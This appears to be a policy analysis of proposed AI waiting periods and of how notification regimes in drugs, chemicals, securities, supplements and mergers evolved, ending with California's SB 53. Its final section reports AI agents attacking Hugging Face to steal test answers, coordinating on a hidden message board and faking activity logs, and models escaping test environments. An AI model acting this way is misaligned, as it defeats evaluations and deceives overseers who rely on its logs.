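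### The waits proposed for AI

The state laws contain no waiting period, and neither did the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft followed California in letting a developer publish its report on the day of deployment. Other proposals do set a number of days, but for very different things.

| Source | Length | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
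|---|---|---|---|
| Draft executive order, May 2026 | Up to 90 days | Voluntary government access before release to other trusted partners | President Trump did not sign it |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | The same | Signed |
| Warner's Secure AI Act, July 2026 | At least 21 days | Compulsory NSA access before release | Bill |
| Warner's later bill | 45 days | Release | Bill |
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Proposal |
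| AI Futures Project | 9 months | Use of a model in AI research | Proposal |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | Use of a much stronger model to improve future ones | Proposal for legislation |
| Anthropic | 14 days | Use of its own new frontier models to improve future ones | Voluntary experiment |

The two executive orders belong in the table only with a qualification. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported the cut from 90 days to 30. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, companies may choose to give the government access for "up to" 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order therefore limits the government's access to 30 days but sets no minimum wait for the company, so a developer could offer five days,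 or none, without breaking it.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model in research to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

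He would combine this with an objection power. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, argues that the government should be able to block training, internal use and commercial release where the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate negotiators were preparing in September would also let the government block unsafe models.

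Anthropic's own commitment is much shorter, at 14 days. For that long after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not apply it to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models," as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The commitment does not cover safety research or sales to customers. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models while its safety and security measures catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

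Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to competitive and investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time. A legally required wait would remove part of the pressure, because domestic rivals would have to wait too. It would also stop a company from shortening its wait when a competitor got ahead.

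Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models separated the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous stage, six waits would add up to only 84 days. The forecasters Gould and Bostock have since estimated the effect in more detail, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), they found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

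Lifland used the same group's model with different milestones. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and he generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. But they suggest that delay alone is a weak argument for waits of this length. The better argument is that somebody could examine each model before it helps to build the next, and stop it if necessary, though Anthropic's version leaves that decision to Anthropic.

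### Foreign competitors

President Trump pulled the May draft because he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to hurt the American lead over China. How much a waiting period would shorten that lead depends on when the wait comes. In the example with a model every two months, a 45-day wait before release would delay each model by 45 days, but the developer would still release six a year. Its lead would therefore shrink by 45 days in total, not by another 45 days with each model.

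A waiting period on research use causes a longer delay because each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would become a 126-day delay. A government that believed its companies were six months ahead might accept a delay of 60 days but not one of 126.

In the summary given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for waits of a few weeks or months. Lifland, who thinks that making superintelligence safe requires slowing down for many years, points out that the American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown probably requires an agreement with China.

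### Leaks

A waiting period could make leaks more likely if companies have to hand over secret material. Under Warner's Secure AI Act, a developer would give the NSA the weights and all the software needed to run the model, so there would be a second copy for a spy to steal. The signed executive order calls for confidentiality and for protections against insider leaks and cyberattacks.

Merger law deals with part of this problem by exempting filings from freedom of information requests and forbidding officials to publish them, except where a legal proceeding requires it. That protects business secrets from competitors, but not from a foreign intelligence service. A waiting period need not involve moving the weights. Under annawang's design, the auditor receives only the hash, from which nobody can reconstruct the model, and evaluators could test the model on the developer's own computers.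 The developer would have to protect the weights while it waited, as it must anyway.

### Deadlines that pass without a review

Officials may let the time run out. The FTC calls its own initial deadlines "extraordinarily short", and HSE says that a notification will not necessarily lead to an inspector's visit. An AI regulator could have a heavy workload. If the five to ten American developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted each finished six models a year, the regulator would have 30 to 60 evaluations to do. If each evaluation took a team six weeks, it would need four to seven teams working without a break.

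Letting low-risk cases through unread is part of how such a system saves money. This becomes dangerous if the regulator can't tell which cases are low-risk, or if the end of the wait counts as approval. Merger law guards against the second problem by letting an agency challenge a merger even after the waiting period expires. An AI law could include the same rule and forbid companies from advertising an expired wait as official clearance. For the most dangerous models, it could follow the British GMO rules and treat the regulator's silence as a refusal, although any backlog would then delay developers.

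### Delay to defensive uses

A waiting period keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software could help a hospital repair its systems, and 45 days is a long time to wait if criminals already have a similar one.

Exceptions can reduce the problem. Under annawang's proposal, an auditor could permit early use of one named version to respond to a specific incident, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the permission. Under the June order, selected partners that defend critical infrastructure would get early access, which could continue while the general public waited. Either exception needs limits, because a model that finds weaknesses for a hospital can also find them for a thief, and nearly every developer could describe its product as defensive.

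Amodei's waiting period largely avoids the difficulty because it restricts only research on better models. A hospital could use the new model on its first day, but the waiting period wouldn't stop a criminal from using it that day too. A government worried about both misuse and runaway self-improvement would therefore need two different waiting periods.

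## What became of notification regimes in other fields

Legislators have set notice periods for other industries since at least the 1930s, so some of those regimes have had decades to change. Notification regimes should tend to become approval systems if Belfield is right, but should last and prevent approval systems if Brennan and colleagues are right. Of the six regimes below, two became approval systems, two changed little, and two started with prior approval and moved toward notice.

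### New drugs, 1938 to 1962

Bills requiring American companies to show that new medicines were safe had been stalled since 1933, according to a history by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and Congress passed the requirement the next year.

As passed, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) required a company to file an application with full reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials intervened. They could postpone that date to at most 180 days after filing, or refuse the application after offering the company a hearing. One ground for refusal was that they had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe, so they did not have to prove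 that it was dangerous.

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, began reviewing drugs under this system in August 1960. In an oral history for the FDA, she recalled that about a dozen medical officers did the work, some of them half-time. Her supervisors gave her thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. The American licensee, Merrell, filed its application on 12 September, so the sixty days would end on 11 November.

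Reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, in case nobody had yet written to the company about a problem. Kelsey had heard that a drug was once approved because someone forgot to write. She and her colleagues stopped the clock on Merrell's thalidomide application by telling the company it was incomplete. The chemist and the pharmacologist had found faults, and Kelsey thought many of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. Merrell sent more information, the reviewers found more gaps, and Merrell applied again.

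A wait of 60 or 180 days would not by itself have kept thalidomide off the market. Kelsey came across a report of nerve damage from the drug in a British medical journal in late January or early February 1961. The longest postponement the Act allowed, 180 days, would have ended on 11 March, and foreign health officials linked thalidomide to severe birth defects only that autumn. Kelsey succeeded because she could send the application back as often as necessary, on the ground that the company had not shown the drug to be safe.

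The system also had a gap, because the Act let companies supply unapproved drugs to experts for research. While Kelsey was asking for better evidence, Merrell distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA later identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug. An AI law that made companies wait only before general release could have a similar gap, because developers often give a new model to selected partners first.

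Congress reversed the default in October 1962, after 24 years. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, at first mainly about prices. By 1961 he had a bill that included tighter control of drug research, which manufacturers and much of the medical profession opposed. The bill passed after thalidomide became a scandal, though without its price controls. Companies now had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it. The FDA had 180 days to decide, or longer if the review required it.

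Thalidomide was a slightly odd reason for this reform, since the old law had kept the drug off the American market. Congress was reacting to a catastrophe abroad and a narrow escape at home, and it had a bill ready. Belfield could fairly count this as a case of growth, because legislators strengthened an existing regime, but 24 years of reviewing applications had not been enough to persuade them to do so.

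A later FDA review found that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. The 1938 law required evidence only of safety, so this finding is little evidence for or against the sixty-day default.

### New chemicals, 1976 to 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. If the EPA did nothing, production could begin. The agency could object, but the pre-reform procedure for doing so, set out in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2010), was awkward to use.

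Suppose a company sent its notice on 1 March, so that the 90 days ended on 30 May. If the EPA knew too little about the chemical and thought it might pose an unreasonable risk, it had until 15 April to propose an order restricting or forbidding production. The company then had 30 days to object. If it objected on 15 May, the order would not take effect, and the EPA had 15 days left to get a federal judge to stop production. The agency could extend the 90-day period by up to 90 days for good cause. An FDA reviewer in the same position could refuse the application and leave the company to appeal.

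Companies had little reason to test their chemicals before notifying the EPA. Some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the law did not require them. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA mostly had to predict a chemical's effects from those of similar molecules. The GAO recommended that Congress consider giving the EPA more authority, and Congress did so in 2016.

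Before 2016, the EPA made formal risk determinations on about 20% of new chemicals and dropped the other 80% from review. Freedhoff (2026), who helped negotiate the 2016 law as a congressional aide and later ran the EPA's chemicals office, gave a Senate committee two reasons in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D*. In some cases, she said, staff took a quick look and felt confident that the chemical was safe. In others, they did not know enough, and the 90-day review period ended before they could act.

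The 2016 amendments reversed the default, and the U.S. Code now bars a company from making a new chemical until the EPA has reviewed the notice and made a finding about the chemical's risk. If the agency has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order limiting or prohibiting production as far as safety requires. If it misses its deadline, it normally has to refund the company's fee, but the company must still wait for the finding.

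EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* and *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* show the change clearly.

| | 1979 to June 2016 | June 2016 to 1 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices counted | 40,151 submitted | 2,267 completed |
| Restricted or kept off the market | 3,286 (8%) | 1,024 (45%) |
| Withdrawn | 2,082 (5%), counting only those facing EPA action | 466 (21%), counting all |
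| Allowed without restriction | About 87% | 777 (34%) |

The earlier figures assume that no chemical appears twice, but they agree with Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA*, which estimates that 10% to 15% of new chemicals faced regulatory action before the reform. The share that the EPA restricted or blocked rose more than fivefold. The new default does not explain all of the rise, because Congress also told the agency to ignore costs when judging risk and required it to issue orders that had been optional.

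Refusals were still rare. The EPA kept only 23 chemicals off the market in almost nine years, and an appeals court set aside nine of those decisions. The agency mostly used its new position to impose conditions, and how often it did so depended heavily on who was running the agency. Under the same statute, it let 66% of completed cases through without restriction in the 2019 fiscal year and 14% in 2023.

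Approval also brought long delays. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), EPA typically met the deadline in less than 10% of the reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022. The reform had increased its workload about fivefold. On 1 April 2025 it had 427 notices under review, roughly two years' work at the previous fiscal year's rate. Freedhoff blames the delays mainly on a lack of resources under four administrations, and says the number of staff administering the law has since fallen from roughly 360 to about 320. Chemicals can no longer go on sale unexamined when the agency is short of staff, so harmless ones have to wait too.

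### How the chemical industry came to support approval

No single disaster led to the 2016 law. The industry's explanation, in the American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, is that the public had lost confidence in the EPA's assessments, states were passing their own laws, and buyers were dropping products. More than 150 business groups supported the reform, as did environmental and labour organisations. The House passed it 403 to 12, and the Senate passed it unanimously.

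The companies got limited preemption in return. The EPA's final decisions on a chemical override most state restrictions on it, but only within the scope of what the agency evaluated, and states may still require companies to report information. The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the opposite for AI by barring new state reporting duties whether or not any federal official had examined a model.

Congress may also have approved a bigger change than it intended, so one of the clearest cases of notification becoming approval may be partly the result of a misunderstanding. Freedhoff remembers the EPA telling negotiators that the new rules for new chemicals would simply write its existing practice into law. When she arrived at the agency, career staff told her the final text had shocked them. Within months of the vote, EPA (2016) was explaining that the statute had changed "the fundamental nature"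 of its review.

The change may not be permanent. In March 2026 the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2026) held a hearing on draft legislation to change the review of new chemicals. Freedhoff warned that the draft left unclear what would happen if the review period ran out, and that letting the chemical go on sale in that case would restore the weaker pre-2016 system. By mid-year, neither this draft nor a similar one in the House had been introduced, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, expected that Congress might renew the EPA's power to charge fees by year-end but would probably not change the law's substance.

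### Securities: a deliberate choice of disclosure

In 1911, Kansas began to let officials block the sale of shares they considered unfair or unsound, a practice known as merit review. Many states had followed by the time Congress wrote the Securities Act of 1933. An early draft of the Act included a similar power, but Congress dropped it.

Under the Act, a company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. The statement takes effect after 20 days unless the regulator steps in. The regulator, which since 1934 has been the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can stop a statement that is false or leaves out something important, but it cannot stop a truthful one because the investment is bad. The Act also forbids anyone to tell buyers that registration means official approval.

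In practice, most companies give up the 20-day default. They add a clause that postpones the effective date until the SEC's staff have finished asking questions, because few want to sell shares while the regulator is unhappy with their paperwork. The staff therefore do something close to approving the documents, though not the investments. But the default still matters. During the federal shutdown in the autumn of 2025, when most of the SEC's staff were on leave, some companies left the clause out and went public once the 20 days had passed.

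Congress did not replace disclosure with merit review after later financial disasters. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress required better company accounts and put auditors under a new supervisor. After the financial crisis of 2008, it tightened the supervision of banks and derivatives. Neither reform let the SEC refuse an ordinary share offering because it considered the shares a bad investment.

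The federal law eventually displaced the stricter state laws. In 1996 Congress stopped the states from applying merit review to shares listed on the main national exchanges. Brennan and colleagues fear that a weaker federal law could also displace stronger state laws on AI, although in securities the two coexisted for 63 years.

The Securities Act relies on disclosure to protect share buyers, who can read a prospectus, or pay someone to read it, and decide not to buy. Those who want AI regulation to stop at disclosure can point to the Act's long survival, but a bad share mainly harms its buyer. If a criminal used an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, and they could not protect themselves by reading its model report.

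### Dietary ingredients: notice with little behind it

Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company must notify the FDA 75 days before selling a supplement with an ingredient that was not on the American market before October of that year, and explain why it expects the product to be safe. There are some exceptions for substances already in food. The company may start selling if the FDA doesn't reply. If the FDA replies that the evidence is inadequate, the company takes a legal risk by going ahead, but the FDA has to build a case against the product to get it off the shelves. The FDA therefore has much less power over new supplements than over new drugs, which need its approval before they can be sold.

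The history of the 1994 supplement law supports the critics of notification better than any other case does. In the early 1990s the FDA was preparing stricter controls on supplements. Manufacturers and their customers campaigned hard against them, and Congress passed the 1994 law instead.

The FDA banned ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, in 2004 after it was linked to heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The notice requirement had not helped, because it covered only new ingredients and ephedra was an old one. Two years later Congress required companies to report serious harm from supplements to the FDA, but it did not require approval of new ingredients. In 2022, Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Braun proposed requiring companies to at least give the agency a list of their products, but Congress did not pass even that. American state AI laws have also expanded so far by requiring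 more information.

### Where approval gave way to notice

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that they might create a dangerous microbe. They paused certain experiments and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the risks. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines that banned some experiments and required review before others could begin. Institutions that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, and private companies followed them voluntarily.

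The NIH loosened the rules several times between 1978 and 1983. Researchers had done a great deal of work without a serious accident, and experiments designed to test the feared dangers had mostly given reassuring results. The NIH exempted many experiments. Others only require scientists to notify their institution's biosafety committee when they start work, and the 2024 edition of the rules keeps this category. Riskier work still needs approval first. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for one narrow field, dangerous research that makes germs more harmful or easier to spread.

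The NIH could relax the rules safely because it began with strict ones. Researchers collected the reassuring evidence while review was still in place, and most of the experiments were small enough to contain if something went wrong. The case is a good argument that approval requirements can be temporary, but a weaker one for starting with notification, because the scientists started with approval.

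European telecommunications also moved from licensing to notification, but for a different reason. When governments opened state monopolies to competition in the late 1990s, many of them required each new operator to get an individual licence, which slowed newcomers. The EU's Authorisation Directive of 2002 replaced most of these licences with a general authorisation. A country may ask an operator to notify the regulator, but the operator can start without waiting for a decision. It still needs individual permission to use scarce resources such as radio frequencies. Regulators can fine an operator that breaks the rules and, in serious cases, stop it from trading. The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 kept this arrangement.

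Notice was enough here because regulators knew what could go wrong and could usually correct it afterwards. For example, they could make an operator repay customers it had overcharged. A frontier model is comparable only while it stays on its developer's own servers.

### What best separates the cases

| Regime | If the authority was silent at first | Visible disaster | Regulator's capacity | Industry's position | Result |
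|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1938 | Sale after 60 days | Thalidomide, mostly abroad | Small but skilled staff | Opposed the reform | Approval after 24 years |
| Chemicals, 1976 | Production after 90 days | No single event | Overstretched | Supported the reform | Approval after 40 years |
| Securities, 1933 | Sale after 20 days | Enron and the 2008 crisis | Strong | Had adapted to disclosure | Still disclosure |
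| Dietary ingredients, 1994 | Sale after 75 days | Ephedra | Expert, with weak powers | Supported notice | Still notice in 2024 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | No work where review was required | None | Strong | Scientists wanted looser rules | Much work exempt or on notice within seven years |
| EU telecoms, late 1990s | No service where a licence was required | None | Established regulators | Newcomers wanted easier entry | General authorisation in 2002 |

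None of the four possible causes cleanly separates the two groups. A disaster helped bring about drug approval, but chemicals reached approval without one, and the disasters in securities and supplements did not lead to approval. Capacity explains the difference even less well. The SEC was among the most capable of these regulators and stayed with disclosure, while the EPA got its new power when it could barely handle its old workload.

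Industry support was decisive for chemicals, but Congress overrode the drug companies. Still, the cases may be alike in that the usual resistance gave way. Thalidomide made Kefauver's bill politically hard to oppose, and state laws made chemical companies prefer one strong federal system to many different state ones. AI companies now face several state laws and want uniform rules. They might accept more federal control in exchange for preemption, although the FRONTIER Act suggests they can hope for preemption without licensing.

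Of the four factors, an existing waiting period best explains why some fields moved from notification to approval, but at most as a necessary condition. Drugs and chemicals both had a waiting period before they had approval. Securities and dietary ingredients also had one but never moved to approval, so a waiting period isn't enough by itself.

The grounds on which officials may object while the company waits probably matter too. In 1938 the FDA could already refuse a drug because nobody had shown it to be safe, and in 1976 the EPA could already seek to restrict a chemical because it knew too little about the risk. To require approval, Congress only had to change what happened when officials didn't respond. The SEC has never had the power to judge the merits of an investment, so Congress would have to give it that power as well as change the default.

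Neither of the regimes that became approval systems began as an information-only regime, and California's SB 53 is much weaker than even the drug regulation of 1938. Belfield can use these cases to argue that an objection system may turn into licensing, but they don't show that a law like SB 53 will become an objection system. Merger notification is another reason not to assume that one step leads to the next, since companies still don't need the agencies' approval after half a century.

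### Why six cases cannot give a rate

Two of these six regimes became approval systems, but the six were chosen because their outcomes differed, so that proportion is not an estimate of how often notification becomes approval. Suppose there have been 200 notification regimes, of which 10 became approval systems. The true rate would be 5%, but a sample of two of those 10 and four of the other 190 would give a rate of 33%.

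The result also depends on what counts as a notification regime. Recombinant DNA research and European telecoms began with prior approval, so they can't count as notification regimes that failed to turn into licensing. Leaving them out raises the share that did to two in four. If the count is limited to regimes that only require information, with no waiting period, no cases remain, because the other four all had a waiting period from the start.

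A proper estimate of how often notification laws lead to something stronger would need a list of all such laws passed in some period, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. Most would be obscure, such as those requiring a business to tell an agency about a new boiler, a food stall or a shipment of waste. Historians have little reason to write about the laws that never changed, so the rate among well-known cases is probably higher than the rate among all of them.

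### Decades in other fields, months in AI

Drug regulation took 24 years to move from letting regulators object to requiring their approval, and chemical regulation took 40. On the same schedules, an AI law that began in 2026 would require approval in 2050 or 2066. A developer that released a model every two months would have released 144 by 2050 and 240 by 2066. Notification could therefore lead to licensing, but too late to affect the models that people are worried about now.

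But the delays were long mostly because legislators went years without a strong reason to act. Once they had one, they moved quickly. The 1938 law passed within a year of the elixir deaths, after the bills had stalled for five years. The 1962 law passed about a year after health officials linked thalidomide to birth defects. If AI causes a similar disaster in 2027, Congress might pass a licensing law in 2028, even though the average delay in other industries was longer.

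A faster pace could also work against licensing. President Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, so no office had time to learn from several years of reports, as Belfield's sequence requires. Models also change so quickly that a statute written for one generation may not fit the next, whereas the FDA could apply much the same tests to a sleeping pill in 1960 as in 1940.

Lawmakers also had time to act after the two drug disasters. Officials could seize the remaining bottles of the elixir, and Merrell could stop supplying thalidomide, so a law passed a year later still protected nearly everyone who might have taken the next dangerous drug. After an AI disaster, the same developer could release six more models within a year, and a new law would come too late for any whose weights were already public.

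## Whether a regulator without a veto learns enough

People who favor notification as a first step assume that officials learn something useful from the reports. An office that can't refuse a model may learn less than its supporters hope, because companies decide what to test and what to write down, and the office can't withhold permission until it gets a better answer. Research on mergers suggests that notice alone can be very useful, but experience with drugs suggests that companies produce their best evidence when they need approval.

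### Mergers that no longer needed notice

In 2001 the United States raised the deal size at which companies must notify the government and wait before merging, from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change as a natural experiment, comparing the newly exempt mergers with those above $50 million, which companies had to report both before and after. He also separated mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, from all other mergers. A general boom in small deals would have increased both kinds, so an increase in only same-industry mergers would suggest that the exemption was the cause.

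Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply compared with other small deals. No such gap opened among the larger mergers. He attributes nearly all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny.

Wollmann points out in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that the change did not legalize any mergers. The agencies could still sue over a $30 million deal if they found out about it. Some companies apparently tried to keep the agencies from finding out. By 2011, the number of deals with a secret price had risen by nearly 50% relative to the number with a published one, and law firms were warning clients that an announcement could attract the authorities' attention.

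Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that exemption led to more mergers but did not accept that Wollmann had shown any harm. The industry codes in the data are usually much broader than the markets in which companies compete. The authorities also blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, out of more than 3,000. Those numbers are too small to show whether more harmful mergers got through.

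Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this criticism. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and go to clinics near home, so he could measure competition in each local area. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, roughly half in deals large enough to report. He found that the authorities forced companies to give up clinics in nearly 90% of the reported acquisitions that would have reduced local competition the most. They did so in almost none of the unreported ones, even where one company ended up with every clinic in the area. After unreported acquisitions that greatly reduced competition, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points, from 86%. He estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis deal would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million.

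Dialysis may be an unusually favourable case. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* also links the higher threshold to more same-industry deals, but the patterns in manufacturing and services are very different. Hospital prices rose on average after mergers, with no clear difference between reported and unreported mergers.

Wollmann concludes that a lack of timely information is the main limit on merger enforcement. That can be true only because the agencies have the power to sue. Suppose that officials hear of 10% of harmful mergers without a notice rule and all of them with one, and that they stop 90% of those they hear about. The rule then raises the share they stop from 9% to 90%. Without the power to stop mergers, the share would be zero with or without the rule, and competitors would have no reason to abandon a deal before proposing it. The exempt mergers escaped the waiting period as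 well as the notice rule, so the research can't separate the value of knowing about a deal from the value of knowing in time.

These results therefore support the EU's notification rule for AI more than California's. The European Commission can restrict a model, so it gains a lot from learning which models to examine. California's Office of Emergency Services can't restrict a model, but it can pass incident reports to others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, argued that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that incident reports uncover without any new AI powers. The office could still be useful in those cases by informing the regulators.

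### What companies produce when they need a yes

A drug company assembles a large file of evidence because it can't earn anything from a new drug until the FDA accepts it. According to an interview with Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the agency, in WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, the FDA's basic power is to decide whether a company may sell a drug and make money from it. Lietzan (2019) counts the high-quality evidence that companies produce among the main benefits of making them ask permission.

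The evidence also comes in a form officials can check. According to *Dangerous Times* (2018), a typical application runs to hundreds of thousands of pages, and FDA reviewers may repeat the company's analyses, question its staff and go through individual trial records. A private certifier could not do the same without access to all the company's data.

An AI company might produce less evidence for a report than for a licence application. In an invented example, a test for a dangerous ability costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the company would then have to spend $200 million fixing. The test therefore costs the company $25 million on average. If the law requires only a summary of whatever tests the company has run, the company can save that $25 million by skipping this one. If the company needs approval and the regulator insists on the test, skipping it would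 mean losing all the profit from the model.

The company might still run the test without any law. If it expected an undiscovered problem to cost it $300 million in lawsuits and lost customers, skipping the test would cost $30 million on average, more than running it would. Approval power matters most for dangers that would mainly hurt other people. A fine for false reporting does little about these dangers, because a company can leave a test it never ran out of its report without lying.

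Under the old chemicals law, most notices to the EPA contained no safety test data, even though the agency had some power to object, a power California's emergency office lacks.

Requiring approval creates a different problem, because it gives companies a strong reason to select favourable evidence. Merrell's application for thalidomide included clinical reports that Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought were closer to testimonials than to science. The FDA got better information because she recognised the weakness and could keep sending the application back. If an AI licensing office lacked reviewers like Kelsey, companies would probably send it longer files than they send California, but they wouldn't necessarily be more honest in them.

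### Trade secrets

Companies may also withhold information they have. Shortly before Newsom signed SB 53, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) compared it with bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois. All four bills let companies black out trade secrets in their published safety documents. Companies had to describe and justify the redactions, but there was no procedure for challenging them. The New York, Michigan and Illinois bills let officials ask to see the full text, but California's gave them no such right.

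Almost anything can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and its secrecy has commercial value. Hattingh imagines a company with a new, efficient safety test that competitors could copy once they knew the basic idea. The company could lawfully black out the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. He proposes barring companies from hiding information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting the attorney general contest their redactions. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges.

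A generous secrecy rule today could also make a stricter disclosure law harder to pass later. American courts treat trade secrets as property, which the government can't take without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not publish pesticide data it had promised to keep secret, though it could publish data Monsanto submitted after the promise ended. In 2002 an appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though nobody had explicitly promised them secrecy. Hattingh worries that AI companies will be able to claim a similar expectation of secrecy if the first laws always protect their secrets.

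This risk applies more to forced disclosure than to licensing. Hattingh notes that a state has a stronger legal position if it asks for information in exchange for a benefit, such as a registration. A state that wanted to publish more about AI models might therefore find it easier to make disclosure a condition of a licence than to add it to a reporting law.

### California's first year of reports

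*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways in which disclosure laws for training data fail. A law may require the wrong information, nobody may check whether the information is accurate, or accurate information may not change what anyone does. For example, another California law makes companies publish a general summary of their training data, but people can't find out from a summary, or by questioning the model, whether a company used their personal data without consent. It is useful to examine SB 53 for the same three failures.

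SB 53 did not require a report of the most serious AI incident of its first year, an attack on Hugging Face in which OpenAI agents tried to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

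The definitions in the law probably explain why. According to the National Law Review, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it results in death or injury, and deception counts if it defeats the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mission Local adds that the incident has to happen outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and the agents carried it out during an evaluation, so OpenAI had no duty to report it. California's attorney general has since decided to investigate the incident.

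It is also hard to tell whether companies are filing the reports that SB 53 does require. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The office collects the reports through a secure website, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, and the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor may receive the incident reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. The public has little way of knowing what the office has received until it publishes its first anonymised summary of incidents, which it must do by 1 January 2027.

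California's policy changed in 2026, apparently more because of public accidents than confidential reports. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his administration recommended that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training and deployment, and gain the power to shut down a model in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to build better AI. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

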